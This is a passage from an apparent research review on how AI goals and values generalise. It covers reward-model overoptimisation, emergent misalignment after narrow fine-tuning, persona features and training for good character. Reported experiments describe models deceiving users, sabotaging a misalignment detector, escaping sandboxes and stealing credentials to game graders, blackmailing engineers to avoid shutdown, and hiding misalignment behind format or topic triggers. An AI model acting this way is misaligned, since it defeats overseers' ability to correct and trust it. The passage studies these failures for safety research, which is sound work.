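Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, with either one goal or two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. To summarise the choices, they gave every object a score for each agent, such that

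P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If object A leads by 1 point, the agent picks it about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents would pick more often in 90% of the other pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations that training did not cover.

Shape usually mattered more than colour in these agents, the opposite of Langosco and colleagues' result. There is evidently no general rule about which will matter more in a given network.

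The order of training also mattered. A preference from the first stage persisted after the second, even when it had nothing to do with the second goal. Existing preferences could also block new ones. For example, if an agent first learns to reach red crosses and then red rings, its preference for red already leads it to the rings, so it learns to value their shape much less than it would if the two goals had nothing in common.

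This suggests that a value attached to the right concept early on may survive later training. But if a model first learns to avoid disapproval, later examples in which disapproval and harm coincide may do little to make it avoid harm itself. These results come from small maze agents, and large language models may behave differently.

### Rewards written in words

Instead of hoping that an agent will infer the right concept from a reward, developers can use a network that already has the concept to compute the reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CLIP. They described a task in a short phrase, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and rewarded a simulated robot according to how well pictures of it matched the phrase:

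reward = (text · image) / (‖text‖ ‖image‖)

Here *text* and *image* are CLIP's representations of the phrase and the picture. The reward is highest when they point in the same direction.

The robot learned five of eight tasks perfectly, including kneeling, doing the splits and sitting in a lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts, and "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" in none. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing well enough, and that standing on one leg may be impossible for a robot with round feet. One of the researchers judged the attempts and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

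The robot never learned to kneel with rewards from the three smaller versions of CLIP, but succeeded every time with the largest. The rewards' agreement with human labels improved steadily with model size, and the robot's success rate jumped when the rewards became good enough to learn from. This supports the view that larger models have more useful concepts, but the comparison covers only one task and four models.

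CLIP's concept of kneeling still depended on surface appearance. In the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. The pose was the same throughout, but CLIP recognised it less reliably in pictures unlike its training photos.

These experiments also put some optimisation pressure on CLIP's concepts, because the robot could try many times to find whatever scored highest. In the successful tasks, the highest-scoring result was the intended pose. But the robot could change only its own position, while an attacker who can edit pixels has far more ways to raise CLIP's score for a concept. Rocamonde and colleagues leave robustness to stronger optimisation for future work.

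Even when the reward is based on a good concept, the agent also may not learn that concept. The controller might learn to move the robot's knees to certain coordinates without representing kneeling, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right even though its reward was correct.

Later work has used language and image models to produce rewards in several ways. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) reports that a single agent learned thousands of goals described in words, with rewards from an unmodified CLIP model. It also describes another approach, in which a language model turns a task description into a program that calculates the reward. Eureka (2023) uses this second approach, and RL-VLM-F (2024) learns from an image-language model's feedback. Both are cited in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of models that turn images and instructions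 into robot movements.

### Human-like similarities and learning values safely

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether an agent learns a person's values faster, and with fewer harmful mistakes, if it judges similarity as people do. For example, a robot scolded for stealing sweets should also avoid other kinds of theft without having to try each one.

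Their theory compares a teacher with a student that predicts the value of a new action from its similarity to actions it already knows. In the simplest case the student knows two actions, with values y₁ and y₂ measured from a neutral point of zero. Its prediction for a new action is

ŷ = c_new (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c_old)

where c_new is the similarity of the new action to each known one, and c_old is the similarity between the two known actions. Suppose the known actions are two thefts with values of −30 and −45, and the new action is a third theft. If the teacher's similarities are c_new = 0.6 and c_old = 0.5, the right prediction is −30. A student that uses 0.2 for c_new predicts −10, so it underestimates how bad the new theft is. A student that makes an equally large mistake about c_old, using 0.1, predicts −41. Wynn and colleagues show for somewhat more general cases that errors grow as the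 student's similarities depart from the teacher's, and that mistakes about new actions matter more than mistakes about known ones.

They tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", which people rated for morality from 0 to 100. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received a reward close to its human rating. It could learn from only 25 of the actions. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further learning.

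The agents differed only in their similarity judgements, which came from 20 language models and stayed fixed. Wynn and colleagues measured how human-like these judgements were by rank-correlating them with people's judgements of the same pairs of actions. More human-like agents earned higher rewards and chose fewer actions rated below 50, both while learning and on the new actions. The pattern also held for other human values, including honesty and fairness. For the difficulty of an action, however, more human-like judgements gave no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends more on the individual.

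A control experiment rewarded agents for the number of characters in each description. Human-like similarities were not the best choice for this task, so they help with some goals rather than with learning in general.

This is some evidence that good concepts make values easier to learn. But it doesn't test whether a value attaches to the right concept, because the reward was the human rating itself and the experiment never separated a proxy from it. The agents also chose from a short list of actions written by people, so they couldn't search for an action whose rating the model would badly misjudge.

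A simulation with over 2,300 runs gives more direct evidence that similarity judgements affect learning, because the researchers deliberately corrupted the judgements. When agreement with the correct similarities fell below a certain level, the agents did worse than a standard method that ignored similarities. However, the correct similarities came from the moral scores the agents had to learn, so corrupting the judgements also removed information about those scores.

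### Optimising against a learned judge

A reward model contains a learned concept of a good answer, so training another network to maximise its score tests how well that concept withstands optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran such a test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have been too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and checked the gold score, which they treated as the true one.

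Some experiments used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

To describe these curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the model's answers from their original distribution. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the gold score follows

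best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

where α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors in the proxy undo it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

The table applies the best-of-n formula with made-up coefficients. Both columns use α = 1, with β = 0.2 in one and 0.1 in the other. The lower β represents a more robust reward model.

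| Answers to choose from | d | True score, β = 0.2 | True score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 10 million | 3.89 | 0.86 | 2.38 |

With the less robust model, for example, the true score at *n* = 100 is 1.90 × (1 − 0.2 × 1.90) = 1.18. Choosing from ten million answers gives a slightly worse result than choosing from ten. This is the danger described earlier for a harm filter that screens ten million plans, although the coefficients for a real filter could be quite different.

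Random errors in the reward model are not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with equal spread. Then the true score rises, on average, by half as much as the proxy score, so more optimisation would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may go on favouring length when the answers are already far too long. On this account, the optimisation itself causes a distribution shift, and the reward model's concept of a good answer does not generalise to the new answers.

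### Larger judges, larger policies and more data

Larger reward models were more robust, but the improvement was gradual and no model in the experiment was immune. As size increased, β fell smoothly and the highest gold score rose. This fits the CLIP result and supports the claim that the concepts available to a judge improve with scale.

A policy (the model that writes the answers) with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is some evidence against the concern that a stronger network will find more of a reward model's errors, a concern conceded even in the 2024 argument that judging generalises further than achieving.

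That evidence covers only two sizes, and both policies were small by current standards. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold once policies can deliberately manipulate the reward model. More recent language models do exploit flaws in how they are scored during training.

Some newer training methods adjust the policy directly from comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one known proxy leaves others in place.

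More comparisons also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. If comparisons are the limit, raising the gain by about 41% means doubling log M, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million.

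They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score. A curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the comparisons contained errors. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact formula. They chose among or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

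The theory behind the formula assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the quality of every other, so a reward model can learn nothing about an answer that was not in its comparisons. But the reward models in the experiment improved the choice of answers to 128 prompts that were not in their training data, which requires some general concept of a good answer. The theory describes the shape of the curve well but does not explain how that concept generalises.

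A gold model's scores can also differ from a person's judgement. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the smaller policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with only 12 million parameters scored the answers. Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer described a pothole as a weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

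## Fine-tuning experiments on the values of language models

A language model already has the relevant concepts when researchers test its values, unlike the agent that ran past the coin. Researchers can fine-tune the model on one narrow kind of good or bad conduct, see what else changes, and then train it further to see whether the change lasts. If its behaviour in unrelated situations also changes in line with the meaning of the examples, that is evidence for attachment.

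### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. After this training, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

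Betley and colleagues measured misalignment with open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The model gave misaligned answers to eight of these questions about 20% of the time. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose those eight after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

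The control groups matter more than either figure. One group of models learned from secure code and didn't become misaligned. Another learned from insecure code that users said they wanted for educational purposes, and these models also passed the original tests. If GPT-4o had absorbed something from the text of the code alone, both groups trained on insecure code should have changed in the same way. The difference was the assistant's conduct in the training examples, where it deceived users in the original group and did what they asked in the educational one.

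That control is less clean than it first seemed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples gives misaligned answers if the test question also mentions an educational purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of openly available models in which the educational group was significantly more misaligned than the original models. In that paper's own tests, the insecure group wasn't reliably more misaligned than the educational one. An innocent purpose seems to limit the spread of misalignment in OpenAI's models, at least on ordinary questions, but doesn't always prevent it.

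Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, described a later experiment to Qureshi (2026). His team fine-tuned a model on 90 innocuous facts about a person's life, such as his favourite soup and composer. No single fact identified anyone, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and to express his political aims. The training data contained no politics, so the model must have inferred who the facts described.

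### How often the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, where it worked, and on 12 openly available models. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

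The table shows how much lower models scored after insecure code than after secure code, in two training runs.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

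The remaining models didn't show the effect. Model size and severity correlated at 0.67, but mostly because of a few models with 200 billion parameters or more.

The size at which the effect appears also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, but never after training on insecure code. A related 8-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers only 0% to 9% of the time after the medical training. One guess is that a model needs to know a good deal about security to recognise that a flawed line of code is harmful, whereas the harm in telling someone never to see a doctor is obvious. Evans told Qureshi that the relation between size and emergent misalignment isn't well understood, though larger models clearly aren't immune.

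Schreiber and Goldstein think the effect comes from overtraining. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task before they became misaligned, so stopping early often avoided the problem. With medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and none could be stopped early enough to avoid this and still keep 90% of the task. But many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so a model trained to give reckless medical advice could do badly on them even if the values it learned hadn't generalised far beyond that advice.

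### Villains the model already knew

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated what changes inside a model when fine-tuning makes it misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The bad advice caused broad misalignment in every field, while good advice in the same fields did not. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

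The researchers broke the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features and found the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning. They steered the model with these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one, regardless of the subject they had been trained on.

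Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character when it learned to predict text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so making the assistant more like a villain is an easy way to fit training examples of bad advice. This also gives the assistant the villain's other habits.

This is strong evidence that a conceptual representation can control behaviour. The words that activate these features have no obvious connection with the characters the features represent, and the features had the same effect in models trained on very different material. The steering experiments also show that the models use these features as well as encode them.

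When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, it also became broadly misaligned. A reward score carries much less information than a written answer, so the broad misalignment must have come mostly from what was already in the model. In its written reasoning, one version of o3-mini described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

Values seem to be organised by a group of related character types rather than a single scale from good to evil, which makes it harder to predict what a given dataset will change. Several of the ten features represent sarcasm, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtle errors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 training datasets. Models that misbehaved at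 similar overall rates often did so in very different ways.

### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

It still seems odd that a model should learn to be bad in general when it could just learn to give bad medical advice. *Narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* describes an attempt to force the narrower lesson. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers then added a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects:

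loss = error on the bad medical advice + λ · KL(original model, fine-tuned model)

The second term is the KL divergence between the two models' answers on non-medical questions, and λ sets its weight. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The narrow solution was possible but fragile. It needed larger changes to the model's weights and still fitted the training examples less well. Its performance also fell faster when the researchers added random noise to those changes. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again.

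In the discussion below the article, one suggested reason is that a narrow rule has to detect medical questions, and training punishes the occasional miss severely. The penalty for each example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the required answer. Suppose a generally bad model always gives it a probability of 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.69. A narrow model gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases, but only 0.001 in the 5% where it fails to notice that the question is medical. Its average penalty is

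0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.83

so it does worse despite being better most of the time. Another participant objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that they could treat doubtful cases as medical. The objection is reasonable, and the researchers had not yet tested the explanation.

The measurements suggest that the model already has a compact representation of general badness, so training can reach it with a small change to the model. This explanation is less convincing than the measurements themselves. The hopeful argument about alignment depends on something similar being true of goodness.

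### Style, overlapping tests and role-play

The training examples may also share a surface style that affects later answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained models towards misalignment and back. They reproduced the effect but found it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Models also seemed to recover quickly after a little good training, but this apparent quick recovery mostly disappeared once they controlled for response length. Style can't easily explain all the results, though. Wang and colleagues generated the good and bad advice in much the same way, and in their reinforcement learning experiments the model wrote its own answers.

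Overlap between training and test questions is a more serious concern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the activity a question caused in a model before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned the model's answer would be afterwards. When training and test questions produced similar activity, fine-tuning also tended to shift their activity in similar ways. Misalignment therefore spreads to some questions more than others. This fits the idea that behaviour spreads through the model's concepts, but it also means that a misalignment rate averaged over a few questions is a poor measure of how far misalignment spreads.

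Evans favours the explanation that the model is playing a role. On this view, fine-tuning changes how the model represents the assistant's character, and a character who is malicious only when writing Python would be very strange. Wang and colleagues interpret the behaviour similarly. Sabotage is still harmful when the model is playing a role, but the explanation affects whether the behaviour counts as a learned value, because a value has to last and a model can drop a role when the conversation changes.

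Preferences can also spread without any relevant concept in the training data. Evans's team made a model prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the team had removed numbers associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Small changes in the first model's weights apparently affected the numbers it generated, and training the second model on them partly reproduced those changes. Broad spread therefore does not by itself prove that a model has understood what its training examples mean.

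### Cheating with and without permission

Bad behaviour can also enter training by accident. In late 2025, Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real programming environments where cheating worked. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat. Without being trained to, it also deceived users about its goals, cooperated with imagined criminals, and deliberately weakened a tool for detecting misalignment that the researchers had asked it to help write.

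How far misalignment spread depended on how the instructions described cheating. When they allowed it, the model still cheated but showed much less of the other misconduct. When they strictly forbade it, misalignment rose. This resembles the educational control for insecure code. Cheating teaches a model to disobey only if cheating is forbidden. Anthropic says it gives Claude such permission during training, as a safeguard in case its developers miss some cheating.

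Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions giving this kind of permission can become a trigger for misalignment. Models behaved well on ordinary questions but became misaligned when a prompt had a similar form to the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. A concept seems to determine how these models misbehave, and the surface wording of the prompt partly determines when. More realistic training, in which the model learned from its own answers, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

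In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried the experiment on a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, the company's large model line, in 80 environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answer key. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

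But when there was no clear grader to satisfy, the model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. It seems to have acquired a different value from the villains, one attached to the concept of being graded, which generalised well to situations it hadn't been trained on. This is the same failure of attachment described for the hospital assistant, which avoided disapproval instead of harm. It was also hard to detect with ordinary tests of the model's conduct.

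### Training good character

If bad character spreads from narrow examples, good character might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations across 12 fields. A good answer to each conversation required one of the traits. In one, a warehouse manager wants to update the software on hundreds of working robots so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the answer.

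These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was standard training. A baseline model received the same amount of computation, all of it standard training. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Its gain was statistically significant on 30 of the evaluations, and it did significantly worse on three.

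The most informative version used only health conversations for the 5%. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, many of them unrelated to health. On programming tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.66. The gain of 3.7 points on questions based on those of Betley and colleagues wasn't significant.

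In a counterpart to the educational control, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This did not significantly improve results on any of ten evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven. The improvement therefore depended on which conduct the researchers rewarded, not just on the subject matter of the conversations.

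The trait-trained model also refused more often, in 24% of alignment tests compared with 13% for the baseline. The extra refusals don't explain the whole gain, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where neither model refused. It might also have become better at recognising when it was being tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked at 16 evaluations based on real use, where it beat the baseline on 14, but by only 3.6 points on average.

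The model may instead have learned to give whatever answers its grader would score highly. The programming result counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because a model that had learned only to maximise its score should have cheated. But the model may have learned what people who write alignment tests want to see. Language models can predict this well, so good scores on 53 tests can't show whether the model has good character or has only learned to meet those expectations.

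Modest independent evidence suggests that shared traits underlie the evaluations. Across OpenAI's earlier models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.107. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance.

Anthropic's experience suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour generalises better than teaching it the behaviour alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

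A dataset even less similar to the test worked better. In it, a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this data matched the results of 85 million tokens of examples close to the test, and did better on a broader assessment of conduct. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to follow Anthropic's published principles more closely, the misconduct rate was still 19%.

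These results are among the best evidence for attachment in language models. Training that resembled the test mostly taught the model to behave well in the test, while training on principles changed its behaviour in situations that looked quite different from the training. But Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

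### How firmly the values hold

One would expect broad spread in both directions if many kinds of conduct depend on a few concepts of character. This supports the hopeful argument, since developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. It also creates a weakness, because if honesty about medicine and honesty about code depend on the same concept, a few thousand bad examples in either area can damage both.

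Early results suggested that fine-tuning could undo misalignment as easily as cause it. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead worked nearly as well, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

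Dubiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning misaligned models on helpful, harmless conversation can hide the misalignment. After training on up to 10,000 such examples, the models passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, a format that resembled their original training data. Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions and 25% of the time with the Python format.

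The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but 9% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. So a model can learn two personas and switch between them on a cue that safety testers are unlikely to try.

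Fewer experiments of this kind have tested good values. Jagadeesh and colleagues instructed a baseline model and a trait-trained model to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Both improved by about the same amount when told to act as a careful adviser, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply stopped responding to instructions.

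They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

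The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning of this kind. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of *any* reinforcement learning might make a model's conduct harder to change, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the beneficial traits. Running the same harmful fine-tuning on the compute-matched baseline would help settle this. They also did not check for hidden triggers like those found by Dubiński and colleagues.

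Evidence from other stages of training is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from teaching Claude its principles survived later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning wasn't designed to undo them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a harsher test by Tice and colleagues, who varied the models' pretraining data. All four versions became misaligned after narrow harmful fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

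Making values harder to change would help only if those values were right. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that harmful characters could become entrenched in the same way, and a model that had learned to satisfy its graders might then resist correction as strongly as an honest one.

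## Measurements across models of increasing size

Fine-tuning experiments change one model at a time, so they reveal little about what happens to concepts and values as models grow. To study growth, researchers measure one quantity across models of increasing size or ability and look for a trend. Two trends described earlier are that larger image models follow shape rather than texture more often and that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. Such studies test only the part of the persistence link that concerns scale.

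As in the comparisons of image models, a trend with size can have other causes, because larger models have often also learned from more data and gone through different post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). Size is also an unreliable guide to ability. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 open language models. A Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters solved 64.8% of them, while a Qwen-2.5 model with 14 billion solved 51.0%. Some researchers therefore rank models by test scores instead, but this still doesn't separate the effects of size, training data, post-training and other differences between the models.

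### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two models' representations number by number, because the first unit in one model has no connection with the first unit in the other. They can compare which inputs each model treats as similar. One common measure takes each input, finds the *k* inputs whose representations are closest to it in each model, and counts how many of these neighbours the two models share:

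score = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Suppose the inputs are photos of a dog, a wolf, a cat, a car, a van and a bus, and *k* is 2. In model A the dog's nearest neighbours are the wolf and the cat. In model B they are the wolf and the van, perhaps because the dog's photo was taken in a car park. The models share one of the dog's two neighbours, so the dog scores 0.5. If the other five photos score 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the overall score is the average, 0.75. Two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of inputs. Here that is 2/5, or 0.4, so 0.75 should be compared with 0.4 rather than with 0.

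*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to 78 image models. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. The paper then compared image models, given pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, given the pictures' captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more often captions that were neighbours in its representation belonged to pictures that were neighbours in an image model's representation.

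"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who compared what people perceive to the shadows that real things cast on a cave wall. The paper argues that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger networks are better at finding the best one, and that training favours simple solutions.

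Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two things tend to occur close together. With enough data, the similarity between such a network's representations of *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

If a dog and a lead each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.2%, their pointwise mutual information is ln(0.002 / 0.0001), or about 3.0. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on text would arrive at the same number if each scene corresponded to exactly one picture and one text. Colours give some support for this, because their arrangement looks roughly the same whether researchers derive it from text, images or human perception.

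Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and longer captions raised the scores. Pictures also can't show everything that language expresses, which matters more for values. Huh and colleagues discuss the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which nobody can photograph. Agreement between image models and language models is therefore mainly evidence about concepts like dogs and leads, and much weaker evidence about concepts like consent.

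The agreement was also far from complete. The highest score between a language model and an image model was about 0.16, which means the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. This is still well above chance, since unrelated models would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and about 1,000 pictures.

### What the similarity scores measure

Measures that use the similarities between all the inputs at once, instead of neighbour overlap, had also seemed to show convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of this apparent convergence came from the measures themselves. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (EPFL, 2026), Brbić asked why two untrained, unrelated networks should get a similarity score above zero.

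Part of the answer is width, the number of units in a layer. Over a limited set of inputs, any unit in one model will correlate slightly with any unit in another by chance. The most common global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is based on the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones don't cancel out. For two unrelated models with *d₁* and *d₂* standardised units, the expected total is

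d₁ · d₂ / (n − 1)

Even after CKA adjusts for each model's own spread, the similarity score expected by chance grows roughly with the ratio of units to inputs. Wider models therefore tend to get higher scores even if they have nothing in common.

Greater depth can also raise the reported similarity by chance. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, and the best of 1,600 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 144.

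Gröger and colleagues' correction is to shuffle the inputs, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a volcano, and then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

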